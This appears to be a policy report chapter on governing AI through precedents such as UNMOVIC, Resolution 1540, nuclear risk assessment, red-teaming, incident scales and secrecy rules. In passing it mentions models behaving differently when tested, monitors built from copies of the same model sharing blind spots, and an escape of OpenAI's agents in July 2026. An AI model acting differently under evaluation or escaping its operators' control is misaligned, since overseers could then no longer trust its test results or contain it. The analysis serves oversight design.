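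The case is also unusual because Iraq accepted these inspections after losing a war. No inspectorate will get the same rights in the United States or China.

### UNMOVIC and the Blix Commission

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. Reports that the United States had used it for spying had destroyed its remaining credibility. A year later the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA for 16 years. UNSCOM had borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, whereas UNMOVIC's worked for the UN. The IAEA remained in charge of nuclear work.

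Iraq did not let the inspectors in until November 2002. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the 1990s, mostly in 1991, so the inspectors' findings had been much more accurate than the claims of the governments that dismissed them.

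UNMOVIC then had nothing to inspect, but it still had a roster of over 300 trained inspectors. In June 2006 the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, an independent group that Blix chaired and Sweden supported, proposed that the Council keep a small standing unit. The unit would give technical advice on these weapons and send inspectors from a roster when the Council or the Secretary-General asked. It would have been most useful for biological weapons and missiles, which had no inspectorate of their own. The IAEA and the OPCW would have carried on as before.

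The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007, by 14 votes to none with Russia abstaining, and did not create the unit. The UN has sometimes managed without one. In 2013 Åke Sellström, who had worked on the Iraq inspections, led a team of OPCW inspectors and WHO doctors that confirmed someone had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. But this worked because the OPCW had inspectors to lend, and no equivalent body exists for biological weapons or AI.

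The unit that Blix proposed seems the most useful of these precedents for AI. It would be cheap, would not disrupt the inspectorates that already work, and could include AI specialists from the national institutes, but the Council would have to approve each deployment.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council has had more success with a common rule than with a common inspectorate. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the rule to a September 2003 speech in which President George W. Bush asked the Council to criminalize the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The five permanent members discussed an American draft for months before showing it to the other ten members, and the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004.

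The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it identify a threat to peace and make decisions that bind every member state. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the countries that join it, the resolution applies even to countries outside the NPT, such as India. The resolution, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, imposes three main duties on all states.

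1. They must not support any non-state actor that tries to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, or to help or finance them.
3. They must keep domestic controls over the weapons and related materials. These include accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls, which must also cover goods in transit, financing and the final user, with penalties for violations.

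Each of these duties begins with the word "decides", which makes it binding. Elsewhere the Council only "calls upon" states to act, for example to draw up lists of controlled goods and to inform industry of its obligations. The resolution covers three kinds of weapon without changing or merging the three weapons treaties, the IAEA or the OPCW.

A committee of all 15 Council members monitors how states carry out the resolution, with the help of a group of experts. It reads national reports, fills in a table of measures for each country, organizes training and matches countries that need help with those that offer it. It has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone.

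### Twenty-two years of compliance

By August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted a first report under Resolution 1540, but only 48 had submitted a national action plan, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that 157 have named a contact person and that Liberia last sent a report in 2013. It also reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted export-control laws, which the resolution has required of all of them since 2004. Countries can also report laws they never enforce, so these figures probably overstate compliance.

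The committee has a no-objection rule, so any member can block a decision. In 2025 it revised its annual work programme six times without adopting it. The United States blamed China, which rejected the charge, and accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from events on sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. In 2026 the committee agreed on the first draft, partly because its British drafters had left out anything likely to cause a dispute. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) found that in March the committee still had no chair and only six of its nine experts.

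The resolution has still been useful because it gave governments a legal reason to close gaps that smugglers had used, and helped poorer countries get training and advice. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, MacNaughtan stated the British view that no other universal and legally binding instrument does this job.

### The Council as a legislature

Many governments disliked the way Resolution 1540 came about. The Security Council had mostly used Chapter VII against particular dangers, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. This time it made general, permanent rules for every country, as it had done once before, on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the open debate before the vote, India and others objected that the Charter did not make the Council a legislature. Pakistan, which was then on the Council and voted for the resolution,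 argued that five nuclear-armed states with vetoes were not the right ones to supervise everyone else's non-proliferation.

Supporters replied that a treaty would take years to negotiate, that terrorists would not wait, and that each country could decide how to write its own laws. This was reasonable in an emergency, and the unanimous vote helped. But countries have less reason to carry out a rule enthusiastically when they did not negotiate it, which may partly explain the slow progress since. In August 2025, Pakistan was still arguing that export controls must not become a cartel.

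The objection would be even stronger for AI. Every permanent member had nuclear weapons in 2004, but most other countries had already renounced them, so they gave up little. Most countries have not renounced advanced AI, and they would suspect the United States and China of writing rules to keep it for themselves.

### What a Resolution 1540 for AI would need

An AI version might have six parts.

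1. A finding that the spread of certain AI systems to terrorists and criminals threatens international peace, which the Council needs before it can use Chapter VII.
2. A ban on giving such people access to those systems.
3. A duty to pass laws against building, stealing or supplying the systems without permission.
4. A duty on each country to keep track of large stocks of AI chips, protect model weights, control exports and report serious incidents.
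5. A committee with its own technical experts, and help for countries that lack them.
6. A clause protecting peaceful uses and the existing weapons treaties.

The definition of the controlled item would be the hardest part to write. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that nuclear energy, unlike AI, involves well-defined techniques and specific materials. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes protecting chips, model weights and the finished AI systems, but Resolution 1540's methods would suit none of them well. Chips are easy to define, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they can nuclear material. Weights need not pass a border post, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced state attackers.

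The resolution could instead control any model found in agreed tests to give substantial help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This would exempt most of the industry and, unlike a compute threshold, would not go out of date. However, somebody would have to run the tests, and a ban would come too late for models whose weights were already public.

Private developers are a less obvious difficulty, because Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as anyone not acting under the lawful authority of a state. An AI company that needs nobody's permission to train a model might count as one, as terrorists do. A company that runs a uranium plant does not, because its government licenses it. If the Council copied the definition for AI, governments would have to license their frontier developers or forbid them to operate. The American government opposes such licences, so it would insist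 on a different definition, perhaps one limited to people with a criminal purpose.

A definition based on criminal purpose would not cover a company that lost control of its model by accident. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Council in November that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI. A resolution could extend it to them through national law, for instance by obliging governments to impose containment and incident-reporting rules. The United States and China would have to do nearly all of that work.

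The resolution would need nine votes and no veto. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and Russia's representative, Alexander Lepkin, told the Council in September that each state should decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both countries have opposed a General Assembly resolution that merely urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI. A resolution that constrained their companies or armed forces would almost certainly fail.

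A resolution about terrorists has better prospects, because it would let the permanent members carry on much as before, which was also part of Resolution 1540's appeal. It would leave most of the work to national law, which would partly satisfy Russia's condition. It would also deal with a subject on which the members agree. On 11 September 2026 the Council unanimously adopted a non-binding statement that called for an effective system to counter terrorists' use of AI, drones and other new technologies, according to Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*.

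### Proposals to bring AI into the 1540 system

Another possibility is to build on Resolution 1540. In 2023, when the UAE sat on the Security Council, its UN mission raised the danger of terrorists using AI to get weapons of mass destruction. Punzi proposed widening the resolution to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of these weapons, with guidelines for carrying out the new provisions. Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* sets out two options, amending the resolution or writing a new one on emerging technologies. An amendment would build on duties that states already understand, but might stretch the resolution too far. A new text could suit the technology better, but might take years to negotiate.

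Nicolini and Punzi disagree about how much the resolution's present text covers. Punzi thinks an AI system could count as a "means of delivery" if it were designed to deliver these weapons. Nicolini replies that AI only improves delivery systems. The resolution's definition includes unmanned systems specially designed to deliver the weapons. It would therefore cover a drone built to spread anthrax, whether or not the drone used AI, but it would not cover a chatbot.

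Nicolini also rules out treating AI as "related materials", and Punzi thinks the resolution leaves out dual-use technology altogether. Both readings seem too strict. The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology that could be used to design or produce the weapons, if a treaty, an export-control arrangement or a national control list covers it. A country could therefore put a dangerous biological model on its own list and treat it as a related material without amending the resolution. The United States set a partial precedent in January 2025, when it added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to its export-control list, although it announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. This route would not address escaped models or AI in general, but it fits the link between AI and biology fairly well.

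Official steps have been much smaller. In August 2025 South Korea asked whether the committee's table of national measures, last revised in 2017, still covered new technology adequately. At the same meeting, Russia objected to "artificially introducing" subjects such as digital development and information security. In September 2025 the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) and a group of British universities started a project on emerging technologies, described in UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched*. The project's researchers discussed AI at a symposium in June 2026. UNODA has also sought money for an AI tool to help customs authorities recognize controlled goods. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025, but France was the only permanent Security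 Council member among them.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new Council body for AI, and recommends adapting existing ones. The 1540 Committee must finish a comprehensive review by December 2027. It could use the review to add questions about AI models and DNA synthesis to its table, and to publish a voluntary guide on listing dangerous models, like the guide on export controls it completed in 2025. Any of the 15 members could block even these changes by objecting.

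## Whether expertise carries over from one hazard to another

The expert group that supports the 1540 Committee has nine posts to cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so its members often have to advise on weapons outside their own training. Whether such a group could also take on AI depends on how many of its skills carry over. An all-hazards institution would need people who can assess threats, test defences by imitating an attacker, and respond to emergencies. In all three jobs, the ability to organize the work carries over much better than knowledge of what is dangerous.

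### Six hazards in one assessment

In 2022 the US Congress required the government to assess the risk of global catastrophe from AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers the same questions for each hazard: how a catastrophe might come about, what harm it would do, whether the risk would change over the next decade, what could reduce it, and how good the evidence is. It considers four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health.

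The common format allowed some useful comparisons. For example, the risks from space and volcanoes will probably stay level or fall over the decade, while the other four appear to be rising, although RAND was very unsure how much the risk from AI is rising. The format worked less well for likelihoods.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescopes |
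| Supereruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Geological record, with gaps |
| Warming of over 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

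Willis and colleagues decided not to compare the hazards mainly by probability. The evidence for several was too thin, and the hazards arise in such different ways that doing so "would submerge more information than it would reveal". That seems right, but it is a problem for people who want an all-hazards institution to decide where money would do the most good. An official could rank a large asteroid strike against a supereruption, because their chances in a given century are about 0.001 per cent and 0.7 per cent. But the range of estimates for nuclear war is too wide to rank it against much else.

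The assessment also lists response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because nobody knows what form an AI catastrophe would take. This is too pessimistic. If someone used AI to shut down a power grid, people would need food, clean water and hospital generators, whatever software the attacker had used.

RAND had one to three people work on each hazard and a team of seven work on the themes that connected them. A joint assessment office would probably need a similar structure, with most of its expertise still divided by hazard.

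### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected estimates of the probabilities that RAND avoided. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate near-term predictions) estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put this at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 9 per cent. For human extinction, the figures were 6 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI.

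*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months to persuade each other, and could earn money by doing so, but hardly anyone changed their mind. It suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Bringing experts together may therefore not be enough for an institution to settle such disagreements.

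People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This might reflect causes that the hazards share, but it might also reflect temperament. If temperament is the reason, there is a case for asking one panel about every hazard, because pessimism raises all of a person's estimates and partly cancels out when that person ranks the hazards. Estimates from separate panels of specialists would be harder to compare.

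The estimates might have been different with other respondents or other wording. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only 14 of the experts specialized in biological risk, and only seven of those completed the final survey. The organizers had recruited partly from groups that study existential risk, whose members may worry more than other biologists. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage.

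The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, but on average the experts had given a 25 per cent chance to the progress that AI actually made on four tests, compared with 10 per cent from the superforecasters. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, though the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most individuals. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with forecasters' views about 2100, so the scores cannot be used to decide which group to believe about extinction.

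Questions that combine two fields seem especially hard. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. Most thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the eight-week laboratory trial, by contrast, virologists overestimated how much AI would help novices. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median virologist expected 40 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16 per cent. The true figure was 5 per cent. Only 17 virologists took part and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but expertise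 in viruses did not enable them to predict how much a chatbot would help a beginner.

The methods of threat assessment therefore carry over fairly well from one hazard to another. An all-hazards office could use the same survey techniques for every hazard and combine specialists' answers with those of good general forecasters, but it would still need the specialists.

### Calculating the risk of an accident

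Nuclear engineers developed a more systematic way to estimate the risk of events that have never happened, called probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study, which American regulators published in 1975. The study used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as a melting reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and shows what happens next if each safety system works or fails.

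Suppose a reactor has a 10 per cent chance of losing outside power in any year, and needs at least one of its two backup generators when this happens. If each generator fails to start one time in 100, independently of the other, the yearly chance of losing all power is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

This is once in 100,000 years. But a flood could disable both generators at once. If some shared cause does this in one power loss out of 1,000, the chance becomes:

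0.1 × (0.0001 + 0.001) = 0.00011

This is about once in 9,000 years, or eleven times as often. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima showed how important shared causes can be when it flooded nearly all the plant's backup generators.

The logic of these diagrams applies to AI, but the numbers are mostly missing. Engineers can learn how often a generator fails by testing many similar ones over decades, but each frontier model is new, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might cause harm. Generators also fail by accident, whereas a human attacker will keep trying until some safeguard fails. And if a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may miss the same problems, just as one flood can disable two generators in the same basement.

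Even thousands of tests give limited assurance that a model is safe. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no dangerous answers, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 1 in 3,300. Within that limit, a model that answers 100 million questions a day could give about 30,000 dangerous answers daily. Models may also behave differently when tested, so this estimate could be too optimistic.

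Wisakanto and colleagues try to keep the useful parts of the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors trace how a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world could each lead to harm, then give a broad band of risk and write down their assumptions. A band reflects the uncertainty better than a precise probability, but two assessors could still choose quite different bands. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is.

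### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Hatz describes a related proposal to require AI developers to show that certain risks are below a fixed limit before they proceed.

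Safety cases suit AI better than a table of failure rates, because a developer can argue from several kinds of evidence. But Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case during design and revise it until the machine is retired. An aircraft maker could not get a plane approved merely by showing that its test flights had not crashed. AI safety cases mostly concern release, and often show only that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find any.

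The criticism is fair, but AI developers have to rely more on tests than aircraft engineers do. Engineers understand the forces on a wing, so they can explain why it will hold. Developers cannot yet explain a model's behavior in similar detail. Starting the safety case earlier would still help. For instance, a developer could record which biological data it removed before training and why.

Even mature industries produce bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that contractors and officials had treated the plane's safety case largely as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Someone who had reviewed safety cases for reactors could spot the same complacency at an AI company, but would need an AI researcher's help to judge whether the company's tests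 for deception by its models were any good.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. Nuclear regulators have done this for decades. At least once every three years, a trained mock attack force tries to reach critical equipment at each US nuclear power station while regulators watch how the guards respond. At an AI company, red-teamers try to get a model to help with an attack or do something its developer has forbidden.

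Much of the work is the same in both places. The testing team has to choose a realistic adversary, decide what counts as success, stop the defenders from preparing for the exact test, and report the results to people who can order repairs. It should not depend on the goodwill of the organization it tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws similar lessons from aviation and nuclear power, including independent checks, continuous monitoring and learning from near misses. It recommends that auditors examine whether a company's staff actively look for hidden weaknesses, as well as whether the company has a written policy. An experienced nuclear safety inspector could probably do this at an AI company after a few months of training.

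Recognizing a dangerous answer takes much more specialized knowledge. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, began testing Anthropic's models. Its specialists gave the company a list of signs that a conversation concerned nuclear weapons rather than, say, nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic's engineers could not have written the list themselves, but they used it to build a filter. In a test on some 300 invented prompts, the filter caught about 95 per cent of the weapons questions, with no false alarms.

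Biological expertise is even narrower. SecureBio tested virologists on questions chosen to match their specialities, and the virologists got most of them wrong. An influenza expert may be a poor judge of advice about pox viruses, and would be almost no help in assessing a question about plutonium.

Nuclear and biological red-teamers test the same AI models. Both need access to a model before release, preferably without its safety filters, and engineers who can run thousands of prompts. Having each group negotiate this separately with every developer is wasteful. In November 2024 the US government set up a taskforce through which its AI institute could draw on specialists from the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, who kept their existing jobs. An international AI body could borrow people from the IAEA and the WHO in the same way, so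 the need for red-teaming is at least as good a reason to link the regimes as to merge them.

### Scales and alarms

Emergency services for different hazards all need duty officers, backup communications, regular exercises and a plan for talking to the public. But the nuclear, health and AI systems have very different rules about when to raise the alarm.

The nuclear rules came out of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not admit until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to notify others at once of an accident that might send significant radiation across its borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for help. Since 1990, governments have used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Each level is about ten times as severe as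 the one below, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated 7. The scale helps inform the public but is too slow to guide the response. Japan did not give Fukushima its final rating until a month after the accident.

A country must report a health event to the WHO if it meets two of four tests: serious effects, an unusual character, a risk of international spread, and a risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases, such as smallpox, must always be reported. In January 2020 the committee that advises the director-general on declaring emergencies was divided over Covid-19 at its first meeting, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, note criticism that such declarations are too "all or nothing". WHO members have since added a higher level, the pandemic emergency.

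AI has no international equivalent of either system. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code of practice allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines are better suited to investigating incidents than to responding to emergencies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published a voluntary common format for incident reports.

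A single severity scale for all hazards would be difficult to design, because the nuclear scale relies heavily on measured radiation and AI incidents have no common unit of harm. But an AI scale could use the nuclear practice of rating near misses by how many safeguards failed. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would then deserve a high rating, although it killed no one.

Another useful idea from asteroid monitoring is to agree in advance on what will trigger a response. Sundaram and Mani describe how astronomers found an asteroid in late 2024 with a more than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. This crossed a preset threshold, so an international network began sharing information with governments and organizing more observations, which ruled out the danger by April 2025. AI developers and governments could also agree on triggers, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights.

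### An AI-assisted outbreak

Suppose a man with some training in biology uses a commercial AI model to help alter a respiratory virus. He buys DNA from two suppliers and releases the virus at an airport. At hour 0, a hospital in another country tells its health ministry about four unexplained cases of severe pneumonia.

| Hours | Separate bodies | One institution |
|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | The ministry isolates patients, traces contacts and sends samples to a laboratory. | The ministry does the same. |
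| 24–48 | The laboratory finds parts of the genome that look artificial. The ministry calls the WHO and the police call Interpol. No rule requires anyone to call an AI body. | The ministry calls one duty officer, who alerts specialists in disease, weapons and AI. |
| 48–72 | The WHO circulates the genome, offers a team and calls its emergency committee. The government may ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate an attack. The AI developer probably learns of the outbreak from the news. | The institution does all this, and also asks AI developers to search their records and DNA suppliers to look for matching orders. |

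The first day would be the same under both arrangements, because local doctors and the health ministry would do nearly all the work. The second day's work might start later than the table suggests, because a government can take up to 72 hours to notify the WHO without missing a deadline. International rules expect it to assess an urgent event within 48 hours and then give it another 24 to do so.

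A single institution might bring the AI developer into the investigation a day or more sooner. The developer's records could help identify the attacker, or show that he had asked about a second virus. If infections were doubling every three days, a one-day delay in stopping him or controlling the outbreak would mean about 26 per cent more infections. But doctors would learn most of what they needed from the genome, which they would already have. The institution would also need a legal right to the records, or its request would be no stronger than one from the WHO.

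Merging the institutions might even delay the first report of an outbreak. A health ministry can report unusual pneumonia cases to the WHO without accusing anyone of a crime, but it might hesitate to report them to an institution that also investigates weapons, especially if the virus could have come from one of the ministry's own laboratories.

The UN already has a rough plan for coordinating separate bodies after a biological attack. Sundaram and Mani describe this plan, the Bio-Emergency Management Framework, which more than a dozen organizations helped develop, including the WHO, Interpol and the OPCW. It is informal and non-binding, and its listed participants do not include an AI body. The nuclear field has a more developed joint plan, under which the IAEA coordinates with the WHO, the World Meteorological Organization and others. They practise it in large exercises every few years.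 Adding AI developers and national AI institutes to a similar plan for biology would take a list of duty officers, an agreement on which records they may share, and a few exercises. Developers could also use these contacts to report concerns, so one who noticed the man's questions weeks before the release would know whom to call.

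## Secrecy rules for nuclear, biological and AI information

An agreement on which records AI developers and health bodies may share would be much harder to write than a list of duty officers. Nuclear weapons scientists, virologists and AI companies have very different habits of sharing information, and an all-hazards institution would employ people from all three fields.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone conceives it. The US Code of Federal Regulations calls this information Restricted Data and defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of weapons-usable material, or on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Officials presume that any new information fitting this definition is classified until the Energy Department's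 director of classification rules on it. For most other government secrets, someone has to decide to classify them first.

The rule can even apply to private inventors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the energy secretary or deputy secretary may classify work that the government neither paid for nor controls, but must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. In 2001 the department used this power to classify a laser method of enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex had developed with an American partner. A leak does not automatically declassify information. Under the Code, people with access to Restricted Data must not comment on the accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is secret.

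IAEA inspectors mostly avoid weapon designs, because they can account for uranium without knowing how to build a bomb. But they still learn a lot about how nuclear plants work. Safeguards agreements require the agency to protect commercial secrets and, with narrow exceptions, forbid it to pass on what inspectors learn. A state can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so that the agency doesn't receive a copy. It can also reject individual inspectors.

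Iraq's declaration of December 2002 covered its nuclear, biological, chemical and missile programmes in about 12,000 pages. The Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, received the whole text. The ten elected members received a version without the passages that might help someone make a weapon, and some of them resented it. The board of an all-hazards institution would regularly argue over which members could see such information.

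### Biology and the H5N1 papers

Biologists publish by default and argue about exceptions one at a time. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed between people. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

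The US government asked its advisory board on biosecurity to review the two papers. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals remove key details and give them only to researchers who needed them. The journals agreed, although *Science* wanted a written plan for doing this. In February 2012 a meeting at the WHO called for full publication. A month later the board reversed itself, voting unanimously on a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 on the other.

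The board had come to think the viruses were less dangerous than they first seemed, but it also had a practical reason. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) quotes board member Ken Berns, who said there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to the people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". This is an argument for a stronger international body, though one limited to biology would have been enough.

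National rules also differed. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal, while Kawaoka needed nothing similar. The United States could not have solved the problem by classifying the research, because it had no power to classify Fouchier's work in Rotterdam.

### Grading biological data by risk

AI has reopened the argument over secrecy, because a model can learn from data that would mean little to a human reader. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from each type of data.

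| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most of biology | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts or avoid detection | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
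| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who pass screening beforehand |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computer system and take away only results that someone had checked. They could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply only to new data. Scientists could appeal its decisions.

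There is some evidence that withholding data from AI models would work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, and the model performed poorly on viruses that infect people. It improved after other researchers trained it further on human viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If ordinary sequences are enough, restricting the more specialized laboratory results will achieve much less.

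Data access controls might also slow the response to an outbreak, an objection raised in the title of a blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That seems right, but it might not help in the first days, when officials are still deciding whether the outbreak is significant.

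NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same idea to finished tools, with stricter limits on access to the riskier ones. Neither proposal is law. The White House is more interested in using data than in restricting it. Its Genesis Mission aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

### AI companies

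An AI company's main secrets are its weights and the methods it used to train them. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. The company decides what to protect and can publish it whenever it likes. Its security may be weak for something so valuable. In 2024 RAND researchers described five levels of protection for weights, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. They thought reaching that level would require technology that did not yet exist.

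Nobody has settled who may see the results of tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Companies publish summaries and choose what to include in them. In the United States, government policy has changed several times in 2026.

- In June the administration reportedly told its AI testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.
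- In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government later refused to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.
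- In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

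Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed report on how a model found flaws in power-station software would help attackers until someone fixed the flaws. But Britain is one of America's closest allies and probably has the most experienced government testers in the world. If Britain can lose access for a few weeks, an international institution with Chinese and Russian staff should expect much tighter restrictions.

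### One finding under three rules

Suppose an all-hazards institution sends a Kenyan biologist to test an unreleased model at an American company. She asks it to improve a laboratory centrifuge, which separates viruses from other particles by spinning them. The model designs a rotor that spins much faster without shaking itself apart. The company's engineers tell her that an undisclosed training method made this possible.

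A biologist would normally publish the centrifuge rotor design because it would help many laboratories. But uranium enrichment plants also use centrifuges, so the design might count as data on producing weapons-usable uranium, and American officials would treat it as secret until they ruled on it. The company would want to keep the training method, and perhaps the test result, from its competitors.

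| Who wants to know | Nuclear secrecy | Biological custom | Company's trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her supervisor at the institution | Not without American permission | Yes | Only if the inspection agreement allows it |
| The US Energy Department | Yes | Yes | The company may withhold the training method |
| A rival developer whose model may have the same ability | No | Yes | No |
| Other member governments | No | Yes | No |
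| The public | No | Yes | No |

If everyone follows the strictest rule, she can tell almost nobody. The rival developer is probably the most important one to warn, because its model may already be giving customers the same design. An American official could not fully explain the danger even to engineers at the company whose model she tested unless they had clearances, although that model would produce the design for anyone who asked.

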